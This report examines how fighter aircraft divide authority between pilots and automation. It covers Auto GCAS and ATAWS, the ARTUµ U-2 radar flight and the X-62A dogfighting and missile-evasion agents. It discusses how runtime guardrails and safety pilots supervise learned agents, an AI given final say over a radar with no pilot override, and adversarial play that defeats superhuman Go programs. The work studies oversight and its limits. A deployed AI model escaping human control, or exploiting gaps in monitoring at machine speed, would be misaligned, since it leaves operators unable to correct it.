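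Spatial disorientation is the most common cause of ground collisions. Other causes include loss of consciousness under high g, too many tasks at once, and fixation on a target. Popular Science describes two pilots who passed out over the same Nevada range about six months apart. The software took over at about 2,600 feet above the ground in one case and about 4,000 feet in the other. *AFOSR study evaluates trust in autonomous systems*, from Wright-Patterson Air Force Base, mentions an early save during operations over Syria.

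Deciding what counts as a save takes judgement, because nobody can be certain that the aircraft would otherwise have crashed. The Air Force Safety Center and Lockheed Martin disagree about whether two of the three F-22 cases count, as Popular Science reported in 2022.

| | Gulf of Mexico, December 2016 | Alaska, June 2020 | Pacific, March 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pilot | Disoriented, unaware that the nose was low | Disoriented in poor visibility, banked to 135 degrees | Searching for the other aircraft in a practice dogfight |
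| Height when the software intervened | 1,540 feet above the sea | 13,520 feet above sea level | 4,520 feet above the sea |
| What the software did | Sounded an alert, and the pilot recovered | Flew the recovery | Flew the recovery |
| Lowest reported height | 1,430 feet above the sea | About 2,600 feet above the ground | 1,730 feet above the sea |
| A save for the Safety Center? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
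| A save for Lockheed Martin? | No | Yes | No |

In the 2016 case the software alerted the pilot but never moved the controls. The Safety Center counts it because the pilot did not know his height or attitude and would probably have gone through the 1,000-foot floor or into the water without the alert. That is a reasonable argument for warnings but weak evidence for automatic control. The 2021 case looks stronger, because an aircraft flying at about 800 miles per hour with its nose 42 degrees down would hit the sea in less than six seconds from that height. Lockheed Martin based its lower figure on a separate Defense Department review, and said it lacked the F-22 data for its usual analysis.

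All these totals leave out equipped aircraft that hit the ground anyway, so they can't give a success rate. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* claims that the system can prevent 98 per cent of F-16 deaths from flight into terrain. Lyons and colleagues say more cautiously that the designers meant it to prevent up to 98 per cent of historical incidents. A design target that engineers checked against past crashes is useful, but it does not measure performance in service, where pilots may fly differently because they have the system.

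### Where the protection stops

Some fighters are unprotected because they lack the system. In 2022 the Safety Center reported that it was on every active F-22, nearly every Air Force F-35A and about two-thirds of F-16s. Equipped aircraft are also unprotected while the system is off. It offers little help if the engine or controls have failed, because the aircraft must still be able to fly the recovery. An error in the map or the aircraft's position can also make the system miscalculate where the ground is.

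An aircraft's older parts can limit what collision avoidance software controls. *Test Squadrons Prove ATAWS Ready for Legacy Hornet Fleet* (Briggs, 2026) describes the Automatic Terrain Awareness and Warning System (ATAWS) for the U.S. Navy's older F/A-18A–D. The software can move the flight controls but cannot change engine power, because these aircraft have manual throttles.

ATAWS also divides authority differently. It gives visual and audible warnings first and takes over only if the pilot doesn't respond, which is closer to PACT level 4. The warnings help a distracted pilot more than an unconscious one, but the software still has to act in time for both.

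Between 2023 and 2025, two test squadrons flew 64 flights with the system, including 16 for nuisance testing over flat desert and mountains. The campaign included hard manoeuvres and low strafing runs, in which a pilot deliberately dives at the ground. The team saw only minor anomalies and did not change the design. Lt. Col. Timothy Burchett, who commanded one of the squadrons, said that taking control from a pilot on purpose demands "extreme diligence". In September 2026, NAVAIR's *2026 Commander's Awards recognize innovative teams, individuals accelerating capability and readiness* (2026) honoured the team that integrated ATAWS into the Hornet.

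The Navy's newer Super Hornets and Growlers already warn their crews about terrain but cannot recover automatically. Aviation Week's *Boeing F/A-18 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance Makes Strides* (2025) mentions a Growler that flew into terrain near Mount Rainier in October 2024, killing both crew members. The Navy had not released its investigation when the article appeared, so it was not yet known whether an automatic recovery would have saved them. But the Navy acknowledges in its budget documents that such a system could have prevented several fatal F/A-18 crashes over two decades. According to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*, the Navy will now install one on both types.

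### What pilots came to think of it

ASASI's *Distrust of Automation* (2021), a slide presentation that the U.S. Air Force cleared for release in 2017, describes "fierce resistance" to the system among pilots, despite the lives at stake. Some people in the Air Force told Koltai's team that ground collisions weed out the weak, which implies that a pilot who needs the system should not be flying.

Koltai's and Lyons's papers report on the same group of 15 experimental test pilots, so they are one body of evidence. The pilots, 14 men and one woman aged 28 to 65, had all flown with the system during its development. Before the system reached ordinary squadrons, the researchers used an online questionnaire and interviews, and spent time with the pilots at test flights, conferences and meals.

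The absence of false alarms did the most to raise pilots' trust in the system. They also valued the reliability they had seen in tests and a recovery that matched their own training. Many trusted the system before flying with it because they respected the engineers. The pilots said they were more likely to believe a recommendation from another pilot than one from a manager.

Eleven of the test pilots plotted their trust in the system against its capability, once for when they first met it and once for the time of the study. Most started well below the line where trust matches capability and ended slightly below it. They attributed the remaining gap to a healthy scepticism that test pilots learn in training. When asked how much automation they would accept, 64 per cent chose a level at which the computer does the whole job and then tells the person what it did. The pilots with the least experience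 of the system chose the lowest levels.

Koltai and colleagues heard damaging rumours that the system had failed to prevent certain crashes, although none of the crashed aircraft had carried it. Some pilots believed they had flown with it when they had actually used a different system with a similar name. Others thought it would be good for their colleagues but did not mention any benefit to themselves. A pilot with that attitude may see little reason to keep it on.

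Too much trust was also a worry. Three of the 15 said that the system would change how pilots fly, and one had found himself more comfortable flying lower. This explains a dispute about two arrowheads on the head-up display, the glass in front of the pilot that shows flight data. The arrowheads move towards each other as the ground gets closer and meet when the software takes over. Pilots liked knowing what was about to happen, and some wanted the chance to recover first. But a pilot can also use the arrowheads to judge how much lower he can go. Pilots from development testing mostly wanted them off by default, while those from operational testing mostly wanted them on. The researchers proposed a simulator experiment that would give the arrowheads to only some pilots and compare how low each group flew.

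Koltai and colleagues warn that people who helped to develop a system may judge it favorably. Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2016) later surveyed 142 operational fighter pilots online for *Trust of an Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance Technology*. They found that trust varied with the pilot's characteristics, what the pilot had learned about the system, and the situation. This sample is better, but the survey still measures attitudes. Records of how often pilots turn the system off, and of how low they fly with and without it, would be better evidence of reliance.

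### When the machine should not wait

Auto GCAS is the clearest case for giving a machine authority over the flight path, because the pilots it is meant to save can't consent in time.

Taking the controls without asking is acceptable here for several reasons. The right action hardly depends on the pilot's aim, since no mission requires flying into the ground. The software can calculate the danger from position, speed and terrain, without interpreting anyone's intentions. Terrain does not manoeuvre or send false signals, although an enemy may interfere with navigation. The intervention lasts seconds, and a mistaken one usually spoils an attack rather than destroying the aircraft. Automatic missile evasion is just as urgent but has few of these advantages, because the threat may be a decoy and the best turn depends on the enemy's next move.

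Auto GCAS has the override that McDaniel called for, but a disoriented pilot may use it to fight a recovery that would save him, which makes it harder to justify. He may be sure that he is upright when he is upside down, so a correct recovery feels like a malfunction. Without the override, though, a healthy pilot whose system has a faulty map might die because he could not stop a pull-up into another aircraft. The designers' ranking favors keeping the override, since the system would have caused the healthy pilot's death. The balance between these risks depends on how often disoriented pilots resist a recovery, and the published counts of saves don't include those who resisted and crashed.

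### Fixed rules and learned behaviour

Auto GCAS follows rules written by engineers. It does not learn, and the same inputs produce the same recovery. The agents that later flew test aircraft in combat manoeuvres had learned those manoeuvres in simulation. In *Calibrated Trust vs Blind Faith*, Javorsek (2022), an Air Force colonel who directed operational testing of the F-35, rates rule-based autopilots as very predictable and easy to explain but incapable of anything new. Javorsek gives the opposite ratings to deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network improves by trial and error.

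Some lessons carry over easily to learning systems. Developers can rank the system's goals, measure when pilots find its interventions premature, and let pilots see it work before they depend on it. Javorsek recommends introducing assistance functions such as Auto GCAS step by step and flying them on whole squadrons of crewed aircraft. Pilots could then build up thousands of hours with them, and testers could count the hours between the times a pilot has to step in.

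Other lessons are harder to transfer. Pilots trusted the recovery partly because they would have flown it themselves, whereas the appeal of a learned tactic may be that no pilot would have thought of it. The arrowheads work because the whole decision depends on one number, the time left, but a neural network that combines many inputs has no such number to display. A service record also applies only to the software version that was flown. If developers retrain a network, its behaviour may change in situations that nobody has tested again, and a pilot who learned when to trust the old version may be wrong about the new one.

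Javorsek argues that if testers can't predict a software system's outputs, they should at least be able to bound them with physical certainty, and if they can't do that either, they should redesign the system or the test. A rule-based ground collision system could set one such bound for a learning agent by taking the controls from the agent at the same point as it would from a pilot.

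## The U-2 flight of 2020, in which an AI controlled the radar

In a U.S. Air Force test on 15 December 2020, a pilot flew a U-2 over California while a program named ARTUµ (pronounced "Artoo", after the *Star Wars* robot) controlled its radar. The pilot could not overrule the program's decisions about how to use the radar. This division of tasks was nearly the reverse of Auto GCAS, which takes over the flight path for a few seconds and leaves everything else to the pilot.

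The U-2, which first flew in 1955, is a single-pilot reconnaissance aircraft that collects images and signals from very high altitude. It has no weapons and never dogfights, so the flight can't show how a fighter pilot would cope with the same arrangement. The flight matters for fighters because the AI had learned its task by trial and error, and because Will Roper, then the Air Force's acquisition chief, used the flight to argue for a particular division of work in the next crewed fighter.

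### Two searches with one radar

The U-2 flew a two-and-a-half-hour practice reconnaissance mission from Beale Air Force Base during a simulated missile strike. According to the U.S. Air Force's *AI Copilot*, the pilot handed the radar to the AI, ARTUµ, after take-off. ARTUµ looked for enemy missile launchers while the pilot, whom the service identified only by the call sign "Vudu", looked for threatening aircraft, and both needed the same radar.

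| Task | Who did it | Who had the last word |
|---|---|---|
| Flying the aircraft | Pilot | Pilot |
| Searching for missile launchers | ARTUµ | ARTUµ |
| Watching for hostile aircraft | Pilot | Pilot, but only with the radar time that ARTUµ allowed |
| Dividing the radar's time between the two searches | ARTUµ | ARTUµ, with no pilot override |
| Tactical navigation | ARTUµ, which "helped" according to Aviation Today (2020) | Not stated |

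Roper's phrase "no pilot override" referred to one decision, whether the radar searched for missiles or protected the aircraft, as Kahn (2020) reported in *Air Force A.I. test raises concerns over killer robots*. An Air Force spokesman said the developers had deliberately left out a manual override to provoke thought during the test. The Air Force did not say in its release whether the pilot could have shut the program down.

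The crew could switch ARTUµ's access to each subsystem on or off, and on this flight it had access only to the radar. In a column quoted in The War Zone's *Artificial Intelligence Takes Control Of A U-2 Spy Plane's Sensors* (2020), Roper compared this design to a box of circuit breakers. Aviation Week's *AI Co-pilot Demo On U-2 Points To Future Applications* points out that ARTUµ therefore had no control of the receivers that pick up enemy signals, which often show a radar where to look. This may have made its search worse, but the Air Force cared more about winning the pilot's trust. Vudu called the program's role "very narrow" and still felt in command "for the most part".

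The pilot's safety depended partly on a decision the pilot could not change. This would matter more in a fighter, because an opponent approaching head-on can come about ten kilometres closer while the radar searches the ground for 20 seconds.

The U-2's radar steers its beam electronically, much faster than a person could follow, so software has to control the pointing without asking the pilot to approve each movement. Dividing radar time among searches is a slower decision, which a pilot could make in advance, as in the contracts of the British PACT scheme. The pilot might reserve a minimum share of radar time for self-protection and have one switch for taking over the whole radar. ARTUµ controlled both the pointing and the division of time, but a fighter pilot has good reason to hand over only the pointing.

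### How ARTUµ learned what to look for

The U-2 Federal Laboratory, a five-person Air Force team at Beale, adapted ARTUµ from µZero, an algorithm that the AI company DeepMind had made public. µZero can learn chess, Go and Atari games without being given the rules. DeepMind told Kahn that it had no part in the Air Force's project and had learned of it from the press.

The laboratory turned radar use into a game in which ARTUµ gained points for finding enemy targets and lost points if the simulated U-2 was shot down.

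The points determine how much risk the program takes to find a launcher. Suppose finding a launcher adds one point and losing the aircraft deducts ten. Finding one more launcher then raises the average score as long as it adds less than a 10 per cent chance of being shot down. If losing the aircraft deducts 100 points, the limit is 1 per cent. Kahn doesn't report the real values. Whoever chose them was deciding how much to risk a pilot's life to find a launcher. In a crewed aircraft, a commander should make that choice openly, and the pilot should know it.

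The Air Force reported over half a million simulated training runs, while Roper told Aviation Week there were more than a million over several weeks. The work was quick by military standards. Defense News' *The tiny tech lab that put AI on a spyplane* (2021) reports that the team needed about a month after Roper challenged it to build an AI copilot, although Beale Air Force Base's *Old dog teaches DOD new tricks* (2020) puts the challenge two months before the flight.

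### A success without figures

The Air Force described the flight as a contest between ARTUµ and "another dynamic computer algorithm", but it didn't explain what this second program did. Mark Gunzinger of the Mitchell Institute, an air power think tank, told Breaking Defense that he suspected it was a proven program searching for the same targets as a baseline. Such a comparison would show which program searches better, but not whether ARTUµ can cope with an opponent that moves or hides the launchers. Whichever role the second program played, Aviation Week notes, nobody used the kind of countermeasures a real enemy would use to try to fool ARTUµ.

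Beale reported only that the pilot and the AI shared the radar and achieved the mission's objectives. Roper said that ARTUµ did its job "faster than people" but gave no measurement (Sirota, 2020, *Artificial intelligence pilot could soon fly with Skyborg drone*). To judge the result, an outsider would need to know how many launchers ARTUµ found and missed, and how a person would have done with the same radar. It would also help to know how often the pilot wanted the radar and could not have it.

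Even the choice between the two searches may have been easier than it sounds. The War Zone was unsure which radar Roper meant, since U-2s don't usually carry one designed to search for aircraft. Aviation Week identifies it as the ASARS, which makes images of the ground from a distance. The War Zone thought a recent version might also be able to look for aircraft. If that version was bad at finding aircraft, the pilot lost little by letting ARTUµ control it.

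The flight therefore showed that a small team could put a machine-learning program aboard a military aircraft and have it complete a prepared scenario. It provided almost no evidence about whether the program should have had final authority over the radar.

### Roper's plan for the next fighter

Three days later, Roper told the Defense Writers Group (2020), a forum for reporters, that the flight was a "starting pistol." He was confident that the Air Force's next crewed fighter would carry an AI copilot. Breaking Defense's *NGAD Likely To Carry AI Copilot; Next Step Certifying Them Flight Ready* describes the larger question he left open, which was what the pilot should hand over to the AI.

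Roper argued that AI systems of the time had learned from games with known rules, but people run wars and don't always act logically. When an AI has to guess the rules, an enemy has many chances to exploit its guesses. Roper accepted that risk for cheap uncrewed aircraft, whose loss the Air Force could accept. In a crewed fighter, he wanted the AI to have "more of a support function", with the pilot stepping in when an enemy targets the AI.

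Roper expected pilots to develop an instinct for when the AI was performing well, or could, and to give it more to do. They would also sense when it was about to do badly and take back control. He compared this to the instinct that pilots already have for stealth.

He also wanted the Air Force to certify AI operators, as it certifies people before operations. He told Defense News that ARTUµ might be ready for operations by the summer of 2021, after possibly millions more virtual missions, some of them against itself. The Air Force was considering letting hackers attack ARTUµ at DefCon, a security conference.

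Roper wanted the pilot to be able to take back control, but Vudu could not take back control of the radar, so the flight did not test Roper's plan. A closer test would have let the pilot take back the radar at any time and recorded when the pilot did so and whether it helped.

Roper's argument for using AI also makes it harder to keep AI in a supporting role. In a speech the day before the flight, quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *U-2 Flies with Artificial Intelligence as Its Co-Pilot*, he warned of opposing machines that could make a million decisions before a person could read a display. At CSIS's *The Past, Present, and Future of AI and Autonomy at the DOD* (2024), he recalled expecting decision cycles to become too short to include a human. If AI's advantage is speed, a pilot will often notice its errors too late to correct them. Noel Sharkey, a roboticist and spokesperson for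 Stop Killer Robots, made the same objection when he told Kahn that "machine speed" would make human oversight meaningless.

The two positions are compatible if the pilot makes slower decisions than the software does. A pilot can't check each place the radar looks, but can notice over a minute or two that the search is finding nothing where intelligence reports put several launchers. The pilot then takes back the whole task or changes its priority.

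### Replies from outside

Herbert "Hawk" Carlisle, a retired general who had led Air Combat Command, told Breaking Defense that the flight was "fantastic" and that he saw it as the next step in a long effort to make the person in the cockpit more effective. He thought an AI copilot made sense for an instrument approach, in which the crew follows a published path to the runway. He thought the harder question was where in a decision a person needs to be. An instrument approach has fixed steps and clear limits, so his example is much closer to ordinary automation than to combat.

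Gunzinger welcomed an AI that could share the work like a "guy in the back", but he thought the Air Force had disclosed too little to show what limits it had placed on ARTUµ.

Richard Aboulafia, an analyst at the Teal Group, was more doubtful about the value of the idea. He said AI could improve targeting in a full-scale war, but such wars are rare. For at least two decades, American forces had mostly fought insurgents, patrolled the sea and enforced no-fly zones, and he saw little use for AI in those missions. Because air forces buy fighters largely for the rare war, his point is a weaker argument against building a copilot than against relying on instinct, since pilots would do most of their learning in missions unlike the one in which they needed it.

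### Unusual play against superhuman Go programs

Go is a good test of Roper's premise because it has complete rules and no hidden information, and the best programs play it far better than any person. If an opponent can exploit such a program even in Go, the problem is unlikely to be smaller in combat.

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes how researchers beat KataGo, a leading Go program, with an unusual style of play. More computation did not protect KataGo, which could still lose when it searched through up to ten million steps before each move. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned to play this way without a computer's help and won convincingly against a range of superhuman programs, so the weakness was not unique to KataGo.

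KataGo's developers trained it against this kind of play, with limited success. In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), researchers beat the version from December 2023 in 65 per cent of games. The developers added examples of the new attacks to KataGo's training in February 2024, but a further variation beat the version from May 2024 in 56 per cent of games, even though KataGo used 16 times as much search as in the previous test. The attackers still won less often than they had against the undefended program, and the researchers think the extra training may narrow the range of attacks that work.

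These results support Roper's warning but suggest that his explanation was too narrow. He expected trouble because war has no fixed rules, but the Go program's opponent won within the rules by playing in a way the program handled badly. An enemy might likewise defeat a radar program by using ordinary vehicles and transmissions in combinations that were rare in the program's training.

KataGo learned mainly by playing against itself, and that did not remove the weakness. This also casts doubt on one of the tests that Roper planned, in which ARTUµ would fly millions of missions against another ARTUµ. If both sides made the same mistake, the test could miss it.

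Go provides some support for keeping a person involved, because human players can easily handle the positions that defeated KataGo. But a Go player can see the whole board, whereas a pilot could not inspect the raw radar data that ARTUµ searched while also flying the aircraft. For a pilot to catch the AI's mistakes, the display would have to show independent evidence, such as where the radar has looked, how recently, and what other sensors detect there.

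The comparison is limited because the researchers could practise against KataGo, whereas an enemy would not normally have a fighter's software. However, Roper thought ARTUµ could soon fly in Skyborg, a cheap uncrewed aircraft that the Air Force expected to lose often. If crewed fighters used the same program, an enemy who recovered it from a wreck could look for weaknesses that would also endanger pilots.

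### What an instinct would require

Pilots would develop the instinct that Roper described only if they used the AI often, found out soon afterwards whether it had been right, and had a system that behaved much the same from one flight to the next, none of which is assured.

Failures may be too rare for a pilot to learn from. Suppose a radar program fails badly on one sortie in 50, and a pilot flies 20 sorties with it before the next software update. The pilot has about a 67 per cent chance of seeing no failures. If the update raises the failure rate to one sortie in ten, about one pilot in eight would see none in the next 20 sorties. These rates are invented, but they show how a pilot could honestly report that a much worse version works just as well.

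The pilot also gets poor feedback on this task. A pilot feels a bad pull-up immediately, but a launcher that the radar missed does not appear on the display, and on a real mission the pilot may never learn that it was there. On a training range, instructors know where they put the targets, so they can show the crew afterwards what the AI found, what it missed and where the radar was pointing at the time.

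Stability might be hardest to guarantee, since the Air Force wanted the software to change. Two months before the flight, the same laboratory had updated a U-2's software in the air, which the Air Force presented as a breakthrough. The Air Force also said that data from the December flight would help ARTUµ learn. An update during a sortie could make a pilot's experience out of date before the pilot had any chance to practise with the new version.

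An enemy that has found a way to deceive the AI also has a strong reason to save it for a war, so years of successful peacetime flights would make pilots more confident without revealing the weakness. Training against people whose job is to fool the AI would help. The Go results suggest that those people should keep looking for new methods after the developers have fixed the old ones.

Roper's comparison with stealth is less encouraging than he intended. A pilot rarely finds out whether an enemy radar nearly detected the aircraft, so what feels like an instinct for stealth probably depends heavily on measurements and mission planning. The aircraft's shape also stays the same between flights. Developers would similarly have to measure where an AI copilot fails and tell pilots those limits before they fly. Experiments on learned trust can help show how well people use such information.

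When an air force tests a human pilot on a sample of tasks, it assumes that someone who does well will manage similar tasks, and examiners know the usual human mistakes. But a Go program could pass any test against human champions and still lose to an opponent who plays strangely. A certificate for an AI operator should therefore cover one software version in stated conditions and require tests by people trying to defeat the software. If the developers change the program, they should have to repeat those tests. Pilots should also train with the new version before they let it decide when the radar stops looking for enemy fighters.

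## The X-62A and the VENOM F-16s: letting an AI fly the aircraft in combat manoeuvres

ARTUµ controlled a radar and left the flying to the U-2's pilot. DARPA was already working on a learned program that flies a fighter through a dogfight while the pilot watches. The agency made dogfighting the test problem for Air Combat Evolution (ACE), a programme meant to increase trust in combat autonomy. *A survey of air combat behavior modeling using machine learning* (2024) describes a dogfight as a problem in three-dimensional geometry, limited by what the aircraft and pilots can physically do. Each side tries to get behind the other by managing speed, height and rate of turn. Dogfighting is well suited to reinforcement learning because a simulator can score every position in a fight and repeat the fight millions of times.

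DARPA tested the idea in 2020 in the AlphaDogfight Trials. Eight companies built agents, programs that choose and carry out actions on their own, and the agents fought each other in knockout tournaments. An AI agent then beat a human pilot in all five matches in a simulator. But The Washington Times (2024) reported that its developers had not yet trained it to obey the rules that keep pilots safe. In a real training fight, for example, a pilot must keep a minimum distance from the opponent, even if that means giving up a shot. The five wins therefore don't show how well the agent would fight with people aboard.

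### From the simulator to an F-16

ACE's test aircraft was the X-62A, a modified two-seat F-16 that can imitate the handling of other aircraft, from a Cessna to a 747. The U.S. Air Force Test Pilot School operates it in California. Edwards Air Force Base's *DoD artificial intelligence agents successfully pilot fighter jet* records 12 flights between 1 and 16 December 2022, in which agents from ACE and from an Air Force Research Laboratory project flew advanced fighter manoeuvres. In early sorties the agents fought simulated opponents, so there was no risk of colliding with a second aircraft. DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) reports that the programme moved from on-screen dogfights to a real F-16 in less than three years.

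ACE flew 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023, according to Defense One's *An AI took on a human pilot in a DARPA-sponsored dogfight* (2024). The team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software during them. FLYING's *DARPA Achieves Major Breakthrough with AI-Controlled Aircraft* reports that engineers retrained the AI daily and reprogrammed the aircraft overnight. Colonel James Valpiani, then head of the Test Pilot School, said the team could load new software while the aircraft waited to take off. In the air, the team could switch between versions of an agent from one fight to the next.

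This pace helps research but makes the safety record harder to interpret. A run of uneventful flights is good evidence for the team's way of testing but much weaker evidence about any one agent, because the software kept changing.

### Nose to nose with a crewed fighter

In September 2023 the X-62A flew against a crewed F-16 for the first time, with two pilots aboard the X-62A for safety. The AI agent flew defensive manoeuvres first, then offensive ones, and finally the two aircraft met nose to nose. In a video quoted by DefenseScoop (2024), Lt. Col. Maryann Karlen of the Test Pilot School said they came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their combined closing speed, they would have covered 2,000 feet in about 1.1 seconds.

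According to AVweb's *DARPA Teaches AI How To Dogfight*, the safety pilots never needed to take over during the 21 flights. This is probably the most useful result from ACE, but the sample is small. Even if the agents made an error that required a takeover on one flight in ten, there would be about an 11 per cent chance of seeing no takeovers in 21 flights.

Officials would not say how often the AI won, citing national security. Lt. Col. Ryan Hefron, who managed ACE, told Defense One that the purpose was to establish a safe way to test such agents in air combat, and acknowledged that gaps remained between simulation and flight. Valpiani said ACE judged trust by whether an agent achieved its objectives in the fight while following the norms that human pilots learn. This standard concerns the agent's conduct, and ACE studied pilots' own trust separately.

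Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, rode in the front seat of the X-62A during a dogfight in 2024. The aircraft flew at more than 550 miles per hour, pulled 5 g and passed within 1,000 feet of a crewed F-16. Copp (2024), in *An AI-controlled fighter jet with the Air Force secretary onboard*, reported that the X-62A had flown only about two dozen similar flights since September 2023, and that some versions of the AI were already beating human pilots. Without a count of wins and losses, an outsider can't tell whether those versions were reliably better or had won only a few fights.

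A spokesman for the test wing later told Air & Space Forces Magazine that people had locked onto the target in these dogfights while the AI flew (*AI-Driven X-62 Intercepts Crewed Jets in Test*). The agents had therefore shown that they could manoeuvre against an aircraft that somebody else had already found. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a paper by a test pilot of remotely piloted aircraft, lists real sensors, contested environments and uncooperative opponents among the things the X-62A's tests still left out.

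### The agent, the limits and the off switch

An agent on the X-62A can send commands such as a roll rate and a load factor (the number of g to pull), which the aircraft's control software converts into movements of the elevator, ailerons and rudder. Engineers can put another program between the agent and the control software to keep the aircraft within set limits. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, describe one that they flew on the X-62A in September 2024.

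This program, Guardrails, needs a set of limits and a backup manoeuvre. Its designers write each limit as a margin that is positive on the safe side and zero at the limit. The backup manoeuvre has to bring the aircraft to a safe condition, and for these tests it was a level turn through 180 degrees. In flight, the software keeps predicting what would happen if the aircraft began the backup manoeuvre now. It takes the smallest margin along the predicted path, *h*, and uses it to blend the pilot's command with the backup:

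command sent = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command, where λ = e^(−βh)

When the margin is large, λ is close to 0 and the pilot flies normally. λ rises to 1 as the margin shrinks to zero, at which point the backup has full control. The constant β sets how late this change comes.

Suppose a pilot is rolling right at 60 degrees per second, towards forbidden airspace, and the backup manoeuvre calls for a roll to the left at 20 degrees per second. At λ = 0.25, the system commands a roll to the right at 40 degrees per second. At λ = 0.75, the two commands cancel out and the aircraft stops rolling. Auto GCAS, by contrast, does not intervene until the last moment, and then flies the whole recovery.

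Over five flights, a test pilot tried to break the limits in 14 set tests. One test had a floor of 18,700 feet and a ceiling of 22,700 feet. Others added a boundary on the map or a limit of 4 g. The aircraft stayed inside the altitude limits and the boundary every time. It exceeded the g limit by fractions of a g because the real controls respond in a more complicated way than the software's model.

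When the pilot kept pushing against the floor, the aircraft bobbed up and down as the blend of pilot and backup control shifted back and forth. The team could have reduced this by giving the backup more control near the limit, but it preferred to leave the pilot some authority. Engineers don't have the same reason to preserve an AI agent's authority, so they could reasonably give the backup more control when an agent is flying.

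Guardrails still lacks much of what a dogfight would require. In these tests it supervised a person rather than an AI, and it did not limit how close the X-62A could come to other aircraft. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) describes a similar program that kept an aircraft flown by a neural network controller away from another aircraft, but only in simulation. The backup turn also assumes that the aircraft is banked less than 90 degrees, but a fighter in a dogfight is often upside down. Guardrails did not limit angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, so the aircraft lost speed rapidly in some of the tests.

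The Air Force tested further safety rules in April 2026 under a programme called Have Holidays. The rules are meant to keep an agent within limits that its operators set. Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* gives no results from the tests.

Together with the agent's training and the safety pilot, such limits make up three kinds of protection:

| Protection | What it prevents | What it can miss |
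|---|---|---|
| Training the agent to follow flying rules | Many unsafe manoeuvres, before the agent attempts them | Unsafe behaviour in situations unlike those in the simulator |
| Software limits | Commands that would take the aircraft through a floor, a boundary or a g limit | Errors in the measured position or the model, dangers for which nobody wrote a limit, and bad tactics within the limits |
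| A safety pilot who can disconnect the agent | Strange or unwise behaviour that engineers did not foresee | Errors that leave too little time, or that happen while the pilot can't act |

Software limits of this kind would not stop an agent from turning in front of an opponent's gun, for example, because the turn may not break any rule about height, position or g. A pilot might recognise the mistake, but perhaps too late to correct it.

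### Have Remy: evading a simulated missile

In late 2025, students at the Test Pilot School worked with Lockheed Martin's Skunk Works on the Have Remy project. Its agents flew an evasive manoeuvre without prompting the pilot for approval. Taylor and his colleagues had set this task at level 5 of the PACT scale in their imagined missile attack.

Engineers began with dozens of agents and trained them in simplified simulations whose conditions they varied at random. An agent trained on one exact model of an F-16 may fail when the real aircraft behaves a little differently, and training on many variations makes it more likely that the real aircraft will fall somewhere among them. Participants told Aerospace America that the best agents moved on to more realistic simulators and that at least five reached the aircraft.

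A two-person crew took off manually. Once airborne, they selected a scenario and an agent on a tablet and pressed "go". The agent took the controls and responded to a simulated missile. The crew took back control when the agent evaded the missile, the missile hit, or the agent exceeded a safety limit. Lockheed Martin's *Flying Tactical AI From Classroom to Cockpit* (2026) reports more than 100 test points, or about 17 per flight over roughly six flights.

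The agents mostly did what the crews expected, such as rolling upside down and pulling, or weaving from side to side. Capt. Young Wu, a fighter pilot on the project, said the agents sometimes used manoeuvres that a fighter pilot would not recognise as missile evasion. On one flight, 1st Lt. James Wang, a flight test engineer, expected a left turn to begin with a bank to the left. Instead, the agent banked right and pushed the nose away, lifting the crew out of their seats under negative g, and then dived.

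Defense One's *Air Force test pilots used tactical AI to evade a missile* (2026) describes the evasion as successful, but the participants told Aerospace America that they had not set out to measure how often the agents escaped, and that escape was impossible in some scenarios. They wanted to know whether an agent would behave in the air as it had in the simulator, and they agreed that it did. This is a useful engineering result, but a pilot deciding whether to hand over missile evasion would also want to know how often an agent survives an attack compared with a human pilot.

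The missile warning was also simulated, so the flights did not test how the aircraft would cope with false warnings. Skunk Works' general manager, OJ Sanchez, said that the software could become one of a pilot's tools or fly an uncrewed aircraft. False warnings matter more in a crewed fighter because they would subject the pilot to needless violent manoeuvres, perhaps close to the ground or a wingman.

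### Why the pilot takes over at the worst moment

Software is well suited to hard manoeuvring because it can correct its commands many times per second and hold a turn close to the aircraft's limit without exceeding it. It also keeps working under acceleration that can make a pilot lose vision or consciousness.

A hard manoeuvre is a bad time to hand the aircraft back to the pilot. At 5 g, a 6-kilogram head and helmet weigh as much as 30 kilograms normally do. The pilot has difficulty looking over a shoulder for the opponent or reaching for a tablet. A disconnect control therefore needs to be under the pilot's fingers.

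The pilot also doesn't know what the agent will do next, and so may not be able to brace for a hard turn as they could if they were flying it. Wang, a trained flight test engineer, called his flight "extremely nauseating", even though he knew a missile evasion was coming because the crew had just started it. In combat, an agent might start the same manoeuvre while the pilot is looking down at a display.

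The hardest problem is how little time the safety pilot has to take over. McDaniel estimates that even a pilot who is already watching needs about one second. In the closest nose-to-nose pass of 2023, the aircraft may have been 1.1 seconds apart. If both aircraft had been flying straight at each other at 550 miles per hour during Kendall's flight, they would have covered the last 1,000 feet in about 0.6 seconds. The aircraft also needs time to respond after the pilot moves the stick. At these distances, the main protection against a collision has to be software that enforces a minimum separation, or a pilot who stops the fight well before the aircraft pass, rather than a last-second takeover by the safety pilot.

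Disconnecting the agent may also leave the pilot in an attitude he did not choose, such as upside down with the nose low. On a test range, the neutral state McDaniel wanted after an override could be an automatic return to level flight. In combat, flying straight and level would make the aircraft an easy target, so the software might have to continue a turn away from the threat. The pilot should know before take-off which response the software will make.

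### Have Heat: adding a real sensor

In April 2026 the X-62A carried an infrared search and track pod, a sensor that finds other aircraft by their heat. The pod tracked a crewed T-38 training jet and sent the data to an AI agent, which steered the X-62A into position for an intercept. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports 27 such intercepts in eight flights. The aircraft's AI locked onto the target itself, which it had not done in the earlier dogfights. The company and its partners integrated the agents and tested them on the ground in only three months.

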